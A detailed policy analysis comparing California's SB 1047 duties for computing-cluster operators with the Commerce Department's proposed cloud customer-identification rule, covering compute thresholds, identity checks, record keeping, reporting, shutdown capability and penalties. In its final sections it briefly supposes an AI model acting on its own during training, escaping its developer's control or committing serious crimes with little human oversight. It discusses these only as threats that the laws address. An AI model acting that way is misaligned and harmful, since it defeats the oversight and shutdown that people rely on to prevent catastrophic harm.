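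Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving users. In this later stage of training, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each and changes in response to the scores. Producing answers is much the same work in both cases, so a provider might mistake the training for a busy chatbot. The Commerce proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes this stage. But if Commerce had adopted the bureau's suggestion of a threshold for pre-training alone, no amount of reinforcement learning would have counted toward it.

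Uncertainty about the workload would have caused more trouble under the federal proposal. A California operator could have checked the amount of computing first and then asked the customer how it would be used. Under the federal proposal, a provider would have had to judge whether a transaction could result in training before it knew whether it had to file a report, though the broad definition of knowledge would have encouraged it to report doubtful cases.

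### The case for counting operations

The number of operations is one of the few things a provider can estimate before training and check during it. Epoch AI calls this total, known as training compute, "a useful proxy" for a model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use a threshold to pick out potentially risky models for notification and further scrutiny, such as testing, which can then inform the choice of safeguards. Both American proposals used the count in roughly this way. Reaching the threshold led to questions or a report, but neither proposal prohibited the training run.

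Better measures of capability exist, but most need the developer's cooperation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considered pretraining loss much better than compute alone, because a large part of recent progress seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours without access to the model, but it needs that access to measure the model's loss.

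A threshold set at a fixed number of operations may cover too many models as computing gets cheaper and developers train larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The European Union uses 10^25 as the threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose AI, and California's figure is ten times higher. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

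The computing threshold may also miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many tests on one scale and estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.7×10^25 a year later. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, counting better hardware. A $100 million model would then cost about $100,000 to reproduce, far below California's cost threshold.

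### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations and so fell below the threshold (Kaplan 2026). Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still regarded compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

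The low figures include later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. backslashN considered the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large amounts of compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves open whether Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that one of them took about 3×10^26 and that newer methods could cut this to about 10^26. If he is right, the threshold still roughly separates the strongest models from the rest, but Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to check.

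If a foreign laboratory had trained a model like most of the 2026 Claude models, the training run would have fallen below the interim test for the federal report, and the laboratory's American provider would have had nothing to report. The provider would still have known who the laboratory was, because it had to identify the customer when opening the account.

Under SB 1047, the same model would usually have fallen outside the definition of a covered model, but the operator might still have had to check the laboratory. Developers also use computing for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, so a leading laboratory's total use could have passed 10^26 operations even if no single model did. If the operator had counted that total, it would have identified the laboratory, asked about its plans and correctly concluded that it did not intend to train a covered model. The operator might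 never have asked if it had counted each order separately.

A lower threshold would cover more of these models, along with many less capable ones. Commerce could have set almost any figure, since its proposal had no minimum cost and allowed it to use other technical parameters. Starting in 2027, California's agency could have lowered the number of operations required, but a new model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to train. At $3 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 4.8×10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A new model trained with 2×10^25 operations would have stayed outside the law unless the price of an H100-hour rose above about $7.

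## What providers had to collect, verify and keep

Operators under SB 1047 and cloud providers under the Commerce proposal would have collected much the same contact details, payment information and access records. SB 1047 would also have required operators to ask what the computing was for. Commerce instead wanted providers to find out where foreign customers were located and who owned them.

| Information | SB 1047, section 22604 | Commerce proposal, section 7.302 |
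|---|---|---|
| Name | "Identity" of the customer | Full legal name, or every name a business uses or has used |
| Address | Not listed | Home or business address; for a company, also the jurisdiction where it is organized |
| Places of use | Not listed | Locations from which the customer will use the service |
| Beneficial owners | Not listed | Names, plus the same details for each foreign owner |
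| Payment | Means and source | Means and source |
| Email and telephone | Listed | Listed |
| IP addresses, with the time of each access | Listed | Listed |
| Business purpose | Listed | Not listed |
| Intention to train a covered model | Operator must assess it | Not listed |

Both texts required providers to record each IP (internet protocol) address a customer used to reach or manage its rented machines. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet.

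The California list set a minimum. Operators had to obtain "basic identifying information" that included the listed items, so an operator could have decided that it also needed an address to identify the customer. The federal list grew with the number of owners, so a French company with two French owners, each holding half the shares, would have supplied three names, three addresses and three sets of contact details.

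The Commerce proposal required providers to collect every item on its list before opening an account, including the IP address and time of each access. Providers could not have collected those access records in time, because the customer would not yet have used the account. They could have recorded the IP address used to sign up and added others later. The drafters probably meant this, since the same clause connects the access records to "ongoing verification".

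### Wording from Executive Order 13984

Part of section 22604 closely follows Executive Order 13984. Both call for the "means and source of payment", then list the same six items in the same order, from the customer's bank to their cryptocurrency wallet. Both also use the unusual phrase "telephonic contact information" and describe the access records in nearly the same words.

California's drafters probably took this language from the order, or from another document that had copied it. Commerce published its proposal before SB 1047 reached the Legislature, and the proposal contains most of the same language, but the text of the proposed rule omits "any associated financial institution", a phrase that appears in both the order and the bill.

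This would explain why a bill about the largest AI models requires providers to collect details of customers' cryptocurrency wallets. The order was aimed at hackers, who try to avoid being traced, whereas a company spending tens of millions of dollars on computing is more likely to pay through a bank.

The order also listed a national identification number and an address. SB 1047 left out both, while Commerce dropped only the identification number. The Bureau of Industry and Security, citing public feedback, said that verifying these numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Commerce arguably departed from the order, which included the number among the records that the regulations must cover "at a minimum", but the order also told Commerce to avoid placing an undue burden on providers.

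### How the California text changed

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. The table compares the 8 April version (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) with the 3 July version and the final text.

| | 8 April | 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to assess | To deploy a covered model | To train one | To train one |
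| When to validate the information | Every year | Before each repeated use | Before each repeated use |
| IP addresses | Part of the information to obtain from a prospective customer | A separate duty to retain them | A separate duty to retain them |
| Who could request records | Frontier Model Division or attorney general | Frontier Model Division or attorney general | Attorney general |
| Clause on limiting personal information | None | None | Section 22604(c) |

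Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division. One of the last two rounds of amendments, on 19 or 22 August, added the clause on personal information.

Deploying a model means putting it to use, such as by running a public chatbot. In April the duties already depended on whether a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, so an operator would have identified customers able to train such a model and then asked whether they intended to deploy one. A laboratory that planned to train its model on one company's cluster and serve users from another's could have truthfully answered no to the first company.

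By July, the question operators had to ask customers covered the same activity that triggered the requirement to ask it. Operators no longer had to ask about large-scale use of finished models, but they still had to be able to shut down any model a customer was running.

With the switch from annual validation, a customer that placed four large orders in a year would have been validated at least three times instead of once. A customer with a single three-year lease, previously checked every year, might never have been validated if the whole lease counted as one use.

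The April version of SB 1047 required operators to obtain a prospective customer's access records, which could not exist yet. The July version also fixed this, by making keeping those records a separate duty that applied to actual customers. The problem remained in the Commerce proposal.

### Assessing what a customer intended

The final bill did not explain how an operator should assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. An operator might have asked for a signed statement or compared the stated business purpose with the size of the order. The word "assess" suggests more than recording the customer's answer, but an operator that did only that could have argued that it had complied.

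Section 22604 also did not require an operator to refuse a customer or notify anyone if its assessment concluded that the customer intended to train a covered model. The operator would have kept the conclusion in its records, which the attorney general could have asked to see. Those records could still have helped the state find developers that were training covered models and ignoring their own duties under the bill.

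Commerce's proposal did not list a customer's purpose among the information to collect, but it would have required providers to describe how they identified foreign customers who trained large AI models. The simplest way is to ask. Under either SB 1047 or the federal proposal, a provider with large foreign customers would therefore probably have asked them about training, though the federal proposal gave it no reason to ask small customers such as the owner of a web shop.

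### Checking that the information was true

Under the Commerce proposal, a provider's procedures had to let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knew each foreign customer's true identity. This standard came from banking. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) quotes the same phrase from the rule on banks' customer identification programs. A provider that followed sound procedures could have met the standard even if a good forgery fooled it.

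Providers could verify customers' identities with documents, other methods or both. A provider's written program had to list any documents it accepted, explain how it checked that they were valid, and describe any other methods it used. The proposal did not name any document or method that would be good enough. A provider might have asked for a passport, or looked up a company in a public register.

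The bureau asked the public whether it should require particular methods, such as verifying an email address or a payment. The answer would have greatly affected how strict the rule was, because confirming an email address shows only that someone can read the mailbox, while a passport check requires the customer to have a passport or a convincing fake.

If these checks failed for a company, or left the provider in doubt, the provider had to seek more information about the individuals behind it, including those who signed for the account. Its program also needed a plan for customers it still could not identify. The plan had to cover:

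- when the provider would refuse to open an account
- what a customer could do with an account while checks continued
- when the provider would close an account after checks had failed
- how a legitimate customer who failed the checks could get the problem fixed

The second item conflicts with the requirement to verify customers before opening an account. The proposal mentioned restricted permissions and closer monitoring as possible terms for an unverified customer, but both would apply only to someone who already had an account. The bureau had apparently not settled the issue, since it also asked whether it should allow customers to open accounts before verification succeeded.

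SB 1047 required operators to "obtain" the information when a customer first used enough computing to trigger the rule. The only hint of a check at that stage was a reference to the email address and telephone number "used to verify" the customer's identity. Operators had to validate the information only if the customer repeatedly used that much computing. The bill did not define "validate", set a "reasonable belief" standard, or specify what operators should do if the information failed a check.

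Under SB 1047, operators had to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST publishes guidelines on digital identity, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether referring to them would help providers comply with its proposal. The same guidelines could have shaped checks under both texts.

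An operator would normally check that such a large customer could pay, so California's weaker standard might have made little difference when the customer first signed up. But a well-funded customer could pass a credit check while hiding who controls it.

The Commerce proposal also required customers to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner, and required the provider to recheck the accuracy of its information periodically. SB 1047 would not have required a second check unless the customer placed another large order.

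### What American customers would have supplied

The Commerce notice was inconsistent about what data providers had to collect from American customers. In the preamble, the bureau wrote that providers would collect the minimum data "for all prospective customers" but verify only foreign ones. The proposed rule required that data only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, the provider had to decide what information it needed to establish that a customer was a US person, and use "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claimed to be one.

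Law firms summarized the proposal differently. Arnold & Porter (2024) wrote that the list applied to foreign customers and owners, and that a provider would not have to do any further tracking once it found that everyone involved was a US person. Crowell & Moring wrote that providers would have to track all customers' identities and verify the foreign ones.

Arnold & Porter's reading fits the rule better, and the rule would have been the binding part. Many Americans would probably still have supplied the full list, because a provider may find one sign-up form easier to manage than two. The bureau seems to have anticipated this, because it asked whether providers should have to securely delete data from accounts that turned out to be entirely American.

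SB 1047 avoided the problem because its list was the same for every customer.

### How long providers kept the records

SB 1047 required operators to keep, for seven years, "appropriate records" of what they did under section 22604. The Commerce proposal required providers to keep identification records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. These records included the customer's information, a copy or description of any document the provider relied on, the results of other checks, and an explanation of how the provider resolved any serious discrepancy.

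The federal proposal's two-year retention period could have ended later than the California bill's seven-year period, because the federal period would have started only when the account ended. The bill did not specify when its period began, but the natural starting point is the date of each record. On that reading, providers would have had to keep records from an account's opening longer under the bill if the account lasted less than five years, and longer under the federal proposal if it lasted more than five.

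Suppose a foreign laboratory opened an account at the start of 2026 and closed it at the end of that year. The provider could have deleted the sign-up records at the end of 2028 under the Commerce proposal, but only at the start of 2033 under SB 1047. If the laboratory had kept the account until the end of 2033, the Commerce proposal would have required the provider to keep the records until the end of 2035, almost three years longer than SB 1047.

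The bureau chose two years to give law enforcement time to obtain the records if it suspected an account of hosting malicious activity. The bureau also noted that if a customer left an account open but unused for more than two years, the provider could delete the customer's records. If a foreign person later logged in, the provider might no longer know who the customer was. The bureau asked whether providers should have to collect the information again in such cases.

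SB 1047 set no separate retention period for IP addresses and access times, so an operator would probably have kept them for seven years as well, to be safe. For a laboratory with hundreds of engineers, those records would have shown in detail when people worked and roughly where they connected from.

### Privacy objections

In a letter of 26 March 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the Senate, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objected that operators would have to collect personal information and keep records for seven years (EFF 2024). It also thought the bill was unclear about how the Frontier Model Division, the attorney general and other law enforcement agencies could demand the information. EFF supported the plan for a public computing cluster and asked the Legislature to focus the bill on that.

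Later amendments addressed part of the objection. The final text dropped the Frontier Model Division, which left the attorney general as the only official named in the records clause. Section 22604(c) let operators set reasonable requirements for customers in order to avoid collecting or keeping personal information they would not otherwise hold. For example, an operator could require a corporate customer to give a company telephone number instead of an employee's.

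This clause was optional for operators and did not cover personal information they would have collected anyway. That could include much of the access history, since cloud companies commonly keep such logs for security. The seven-year period stayed, and the attorney general could still obtain records "upon request", without a court order or a stated reason, so EFF's complaint about government access still applied.

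The Commerce proposal required a provider's program to include methods, such as encryption, to keep the records from third parties and from employees who did not need them. SB 1047's Section 22604 had no comparable security requirement. But the federal limits had a broad exception for access that was "otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful", and providers could still share information about threats with one another.

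Some commenters on the 2021 notice wanted Commerce to make its rules consistent with European and Californian privacy law. The bureau replied that it had tried to, and that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by an exemption. It did not go through the list of required information item by item. The first reason is hard to accept for individuals' names and home addresses, which are personal data under European law.

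The Commerce proposal also covered small foreign customers, so although its records would have been better protected, a leak could have exposed the home addresses of many individuals.

### Would a false identity have worked?

The easiest way to avoid the federal check would have been to pretend to be American. The proposal exempted accounts held entirely by Americans, so the provider would have had no federal duty to keep the customer's access records or recheck its information. A foreign hacker with a stolen American identity would have had to pass only the initial "due diligence", and the proposal did not specify what that involved.

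A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, would have faced stricter checks under the Commerce proposal than under SB 1047. The proposal would have required providers to ask for the company's beneficial owners, but the people behind it could have named a stand-in. Five partners could also have stayed below the ownership threshold by holding 20 percent each, and would then have counted as beneficial owners only if they had "substantial control" of the company. The bureau estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and keep the records. An employee might be able to look up a company in a register in that time, but not trace its ownership through several countries.

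Under SB 1047, the operator could have recorded only the shell company as the customer. The privacy clause would have let the operator require corporate contact details instead of an individual's name. The duty to obtain the "source of payment" offered the best chance of discovering the real customer. A careful operator would have asked where a shell company with no business of its own got tens of millions of dollars, but a less careful one could have recorded just the name of the company's bank.

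A customer could also have given its true name and lied about its plans. Section 22604 did not itself require customers to answer truthfully, although a false answer might have breached the rental contract. The operator could have compared the answer with how the customer used the chips, but usage is an unreliable sign of a customer's plans. The bill also did not require operators to keep checking after the first assessment unless the customer sought more computing power.

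A customer who lied and passed verification would still have left records, such as a payment account or IP address, that could help investigators connect accounts opened under different names. Under the Commerce proposal, providers would also have had to explain how they would stop foreign customers who had failed verification from opening new accounts. These requirements would have been a nuisance for hackers, who change servers often and would have needed a new identity that passed the checks each time they changed providers. They would have been less of an obstacle to a foreign laboratory that needed only one account for a long training run.

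## Reporting to government, shutting down customers, and penalties

The Commerce proposal required a provider to tell the government within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model. SB 1047 required no report, but the operator had to keep records in case the state's attorney general asked for them, and it had to be able to switch off the machines a customer was using.

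### When the 15 days began

Under section 7.308 of the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal, a provider would have to file a report within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction "occurring" or of having knowledge that one had occurred. The section does not specify which date counts if the provider finds out late. The later date makes more sense, since the duty to report arises only once the provider has knowledge.

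The proposal was also unclear about deals still under negotiation. It defined a transaction as a transfer of value "whether proposed or completed", so a provider might have had to report talks that never led to a contract. But the reporting deadline applied to a transaction that "has occurred", which suggests that the provider could have waited until the contract was signed.

The bureau's four worked examples give some idea of the starting date.

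| Situation | Probable start of the 15 days |
|---|---|
| A foreign company contracts to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines | When they sign |
| A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits | When they make the deal, or when the US company has reason to believe the credits will pay for a qualifying model, if that is later |
| A US company is training a smaller model for a foreign client, and the model turns out to qualify | When the US company has reason to believe that it will |
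| A US company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on equipment in another company's building | When the US company agrees to train it |

In the third example, the American company trains the model itself, so it can see what the model can do. An ordinary cloud provider would rarely see this, and its only sign that a project had grown might be the customer's order for many more chips.

In the last three examples, the American company is a "U.S. person", while section 7.308 put the duty on IaaS providers. A company that trained models for foreign clients but did not rent out computing could have matched the fourth example without being an IaaS provider.

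The notice was also inconsistent about whether a provider could break the rule through carelessness. The rule's definition of knowledge covered a provider that ignored or avoided the facts, but probably not one that failed to notice them. But the preamble said a provider would break the rule by not reporting a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" would normally include a provider that negligently missed obvious signs.

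### What the report contained

The training report repeated most of the customer's identification record, including its payment details and access history. It added the place from which the training request came and the "ultimate" beneficial owner, a term the proposal did not define. The provider then had to describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
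- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- policies for storing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and controlling access to them
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to a model's weights or source code

The provider would have known which chips it was renting out and could have estimated the number of operations from the size of the order. The security questions would have been harder to answer, because the proposal did not make clear whether they concerned the provider, the customer or both. If they concerned the customer, the provider would have had to rely on the customer's answers, and a laboratory whose model weights had been stolen might not want to admit it. The provider would still have had to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete".

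The bureau estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That is plausible for filling in a form when the answers are already known, but not for obtaining four years of security history from a foreign company.

If a report was inaccurate when filed, the provider would have had 15 days after learning of the mistake to correct it. If a customer later doubled the length of its run, that would not have made the original estimate inaccurate when filed. However, under the enforcement section, statements to Commerce would have remained in effect until the provider gave notice of a change, so a careful provider would have updated the estimate anyway. Commerce could also have asked for more information, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer.

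Section 7.308 did not require approval, so a customer could start training on the day it signed, without waiting for the report. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days on the smallest cluster that SB 1047 covered, so it could have been half finished when the report was due.

### Reports through foreign resellers

If a foreign laboratory rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller had 15 days to report to the American provider. The provider then had to file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The same 29-day run could have ended by then.

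The second deadline did not move if the training was discovered late. If a reseller learned on day 40 that a client was training a qualifying model, it would have had until day 55 to tell the provider, but the provider's deadline would have passed on day 30.

A provider with evidence that a reseller was not reporting had to ask it for written proof that it was complying or had fixed the problem. If later evidence showed otherwise, the provider had to suspend service. If a reseller had no working identification program or made no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, the provider had to take steps to close its account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Either way, the reseller's other clients would have lost their computing too.

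In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks but advised Commerce to delay the monitoring of AI training until allies had agreed to complementary rules. Without such rules, a foreign laboratory could have avoided the report by renting from a non-American provider that did not use American computing services.

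### Annual certification and inspection

Every provider without an exemption also had to send Commerce a yearly certification of its customer identification program, even if no customer trained a model. In it, the provider had to explain how it verified customers and detected hacking, give its number of customers and employees, and list its foreign resellers. For each foreign account it had failed to verify, the provider had to give the date it opened the account, its plan for verifying the customer, and the date it would close the account if it still could not verify the customer.

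The provider also had to attest that it had updated the program for new services and threats. It had to submit the same information for each foreign reseller. A new provider had to certify its program before opening its first foreign account.

Based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimates of staff time, the certification itself would have cost a provider between $1,729 and $3,617 a year. Reviewing and updating the program beforehand would have cost more, between $4,872 and $39,624.

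Commerce could demand a copy of the written program within ten days and tell the provider to fix any shortcomings. It could also carry out a "compliance assessment" of a provider it considered risky and request an audit. It could consider a provider risky if, for example, a foreign person was likely to use its services to train a large model of the kind covered by the training report. Filing the required reports could therefore have led to an assessment of the provider.

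After an assessment, Commerce could recommend changes, including measures against the risk of foreign training. It could also open a review under its existing rules on information and communications technology, which allow it to prohibit certain transactions. Such a review was the clearest way under the proposal for a training report to lead to an order stopping the training.

### Barring foreign customers

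The proposal's "special measures" let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or put conditions on accounts. One measure applied to people in a particular foreign country, if a significant number of people there used American IaaS for malicious cyber activity or sold it to others who did. The other applied to particular foreign persons with a pattern of such conduct.

The country measure could have affected customers who had done nothing wrong. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consult other departments, including State, Defense and the Treasury, and consider the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' ability to compete. Some commenters on the 2021 notice had warned that even the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Others doubted that the measures would work.

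Training a large model was not in itself a ground for either measure. The proposal defined malicious cyber activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A foreign laboratory that trained a model capable of hacking, but did not hack anyone, would not have met that definition.

The notice was also inconsistent about timing. According to the preamble, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the rule text, the Secretary would impose it immediately, but no provider would have to act on it for 180 days. A hacker named in a published determination could have had six months to move to other servers. Each measure would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

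### Records for California's attorney general

Under SB 1047, an operator would have had to give the attorney general certain records on request, including its written policies. The bill did not require operators to register their clusters or report new large customers, so the attorney general would have needed some other reason to ask.

The bill would have required a developer to send the attorney general a redacted copy of its safety protocol before training a covered model. If the developer complied, the attorney general could then have asked the operator of the computing cluster it used about the developer. To find developers that had sent nothing, the attorney general would have had to routinely request records from the large operators and look for customers who should have filed. This was feasible because there would probably have been no more than about 15 operators at first.

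The bill exempted developers' safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law. It did not exempt operators' records, so only that law's general exemptions would have protected customers' details.

### When an operator had to shut a customer down

Section 22604 required an operator to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any computing that a customer was using to train or run its models. The section did not specify when the operator had to use this capability so, read literally, it never required a shutdown.

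Earlier drafts of the bill made the purpose of the shutdown requirement clearer. The April version required the capability to shut down "in the event of an emergency". It also required the planned Frontier Model Division to describe AI incidents that might justify a state of emergency, and what the governor could order in response. An operator with this capability could have carried out such an order quickly.

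The bill no longer referred to an emergency by the time a California Assembly committee analyzed it in June. This arguably widened the duty, because the operator now had to be able to carry out a shutdown at any time. The change also removed the only indication of when to use that ability.

A court could still have ordered a shutdown. The July text, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, allowed an order to shut down or delete a developer's covered model, but only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill dropped that limit and allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief". But the attorney general could sue only over a violation. If the developer had broken the law and the operator had not, the attorney general would have had to seek the order against the developer, and it is unclear whether the court could have made the operator carry it out.

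An operator that shut a customer down on its own initiative would have risked a claim for breach of contract, because section 22604 gave it no protection from one. A prudent operator would have written a right to shut down customers into its rental agreements. It would also have needed to isolate each customer's machines from everyone else's, because the requirement to act "promptly" left little time to identify which chips a customer was using.

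### The developer's own shutdown duty

SB 1047 separately required the developer of a covered model to be able to shut it down. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions for a shutdown. The developer also had to consider, as appropriate, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model. Operators did not have to describe such conditions or consider such disruptions, though an operator might know less than the developer about who depended on the model.

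| | Developer | Cluster operator |
|---|---|---|
| What it had to be able to stop | Training of the covered model, and all copies and derivatives it controlled | Any resources the customer used to train or run models under the customer's control |
| Where | Wherever the developer controlled them | On the operator's cluster |
| Written conditions for shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Effect on critical infrastructure | Had to consider it, as appropriate | Not mentioned |

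If a laboratory trained a model on a rented cluster, both the laboratory and the cluster's operator would have needed a way to stop the run. The operator could then have stopped it if the laboratory refused to act or had lost control of its own systems. The operator could not have shut down copies of the model on another company's machines.

The two duties differed most for models that anyone could download. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that the developer's duty covered only models still under the developer's control, which exempted most open-source models. The Assembly committee also assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

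If a company downloaded an open model and ran it on a rented cluster, it controlled that copy. If the company used enough computing to trigger section 22604, the cluster's operator had to be able to shut the copy down, even though the model's original developer did not have to.

California's next AI bill, SB 53, took a lighter approach. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an amendment under which developers would disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident, but would not have to keep that ability.

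### Penalties for a $100 million contract

Suppose a foreign laboratory signs a contract worth just over $100 million with a computing provider to train a model that the bill and the proposed rule both cover, and the provider keeps no records and files no report. The table gives the maximum penalties, with the contract rounded to $100 million.

| | SB 1047, section 22604 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
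| First violation | $50,000 | $200 million |
| Later violation on a contract of the same size | $100,000 | $200 million |
| Limit for related violations | $10 million | None stated |
| Criminal penalty for a willful violation | None | $1 million fine; up to 20 years in prison for an individual |

Under IEEPA, the maximum federal civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a $100 million contract, that would have been $200 million, or 4,000 times California's $50,000 maximum for a first violation. At $2 per chip-hour, $50,000 would rent 25,000 H100s for one hour.

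IEEPA's limit applies to each violation, so a provider that had also failed to verify the laboratory's identity might have faced a second penalty of up to $200 million. Commerce could have set either penalty far below the maximum. The provider would have had 30 days to argue against a proposed penalty before the Secretary decided.

A transaction's value would sometimes have been open to dispute. In the bureau's example of an investment made partly in computing credits, the investment itself was the covered transaction. If an American company had invested $1 billion in a foreign laboratory, including $100 million in credits, Commerce could have argued for a maximum penalty of $2 billion, twice the full investment.

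Penalties could have been large even for small accounts. A provider that failed to verify the identity of a French shop paying $20 a month could have owed $250,000 or more. The same maximum would probably have applied to a missed annual certification, which involves no transaction.

SB 1047 did not define what counted as a single violation by an operator. If an operator had no written policies, the attorney general could have counted one violation in total or one for every large customer. Reaching the $10 million limit would have taken about 100 related violations, and few operators could have had that many customers able to train a covered model.

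Earlier drafts of California's bill set much higher penalties for operators. The July version allowed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, whether the developer or the operator was at fault. For a $100 million training run, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The final bill cut the maximum for an operator's first violation on such a run by a factor of 200.

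The percentage penalties might still have applied to an operator in serious cases. The final bill kept them for any "violation of this chapter" on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Section 22604 is part of that chapter, and the clause was not limited to developers. An operator could have argued that the Legislature had set a separate, smaller penalty for operators, and that a missing customer record does not by itself injure anyone.

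The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees under SB 1047. These and a court order would probably have deterred the operator of a large cluster more than the $50,000 penalty.

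## What each proposal was for

California's legislators wanted SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by AI models, whoever had trained them. The Commerce Department wanted to identify foreign customers because hackers were renting American servers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also linked the federal proposal to keeping Chinese developers from renting chips they could not buy, but the proposal gave her department little power to do that. In November 2026 the department adopted a separate rule for that purpose.

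### The harms California had in mind

SB 1047 opens with findings by the California Legislature that AI could bring advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, but that without proper human control it could also help people create weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. The bill defines the outcomes it was meant to prevent as "critical harm", which covers:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
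- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

For a harm to count under SB 1047, a covered model, or a version derived from one, had to cause it or "materially enable" it. If a terrorist used a model to find a recipe that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, the resulting deaths would not have counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties". It defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have in California, so a blackout confined to Texas would have had to qualify under another category of harm.

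SB 1047's definition of critical harm does not depend on the developer's nationality or motives. A model from a well-meaning laboratory in San Francisco could cause a critical harm if someone misused it or if the laboratory lost control of it. There was therefore as much reason for the bill to cover American laboratories as foreign ones.

### Why the bill involved cluster operators

Section 22604 never mentions critical harm, and the bill does not explain why a company that rents out chips should help prevent it. The rest of the bill suggests an argument along these lines:

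1. A model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train might be able to cause a critical harm, so its developer should take precautions.
2. Some developers might ignore this duty and tell the state nothing.
3. Many developers rent their chips, so a cluster operator can help the state find them.
4. The operator can also stop the machines if the developer cannot or will not.

The link between size and danger was reasonable in 2024, but it has weakened. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 1047's drafters expected some change and told the state agency to keep the thresholds in line with models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm.

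Undeclared developers were probably rare. Few companies in 2024 could spend $100 million on one training run, and most of those were already well known for their models. California's attorney general did not need a cloud provider's records to learn that OpenAI, for example, trained large models. The records would have been more useful for identifying a secretive newcomer or a foreign laboratory with no public presence in California. They would not have covered a company that trained on its own machines and had no customers.

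A shutdown would help more with some harms than others. If a model started acting on its own during training, the operator of the training cluster could stop it by shutting down the machines. But if someone had already used a model to get instructions for making a biological weapon, they would still have those instructions after a shutdown.

Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, so a thief could run a stolen copy on the servers of a provider too small to operate a computing cluster as the bill defined one. That provider would have had no duty to be able to stop the copy. The bill would have required developers to report the theft or "escape" of a model's weights, but section 22604 would not have required a large operator to report a stolen copy it found on its own machines.

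The cluster operator's shutdown capability made most sense as a response to accidents at the laboratory, while a model was still in training or running on the cluster that trained it. The bill relied on developers' safeguards to prevent misuse after release.

### Hackers and rented servers

The Commerce proposal responded to the difficulty of identifying hackers who rent American servers. If investigators trace an attack to a server in Ohio, they can use a court order or subpoena to demand the customer's details from the provider, but the provider may have only an email address and a payment method. By then the hacker may have moved to another server. If the hacker rented through a foreign reseller, the American provider might know only the reseller's name.

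The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its notice that this way of working also made it harder to identify victims and help them defend their networks. A customer's record can help with that even if it does not lead to an arrest. If the same payment account rented four other servers, investigators can look for attacks from those servers and warn the targets.

This argument explains why the proposal set no minimum amount of computing for identity checks, since stealing a company's files may take only one cheap server. The argument also explains the duties to record payment details and access times, and to make foreign resellers check their own customers.

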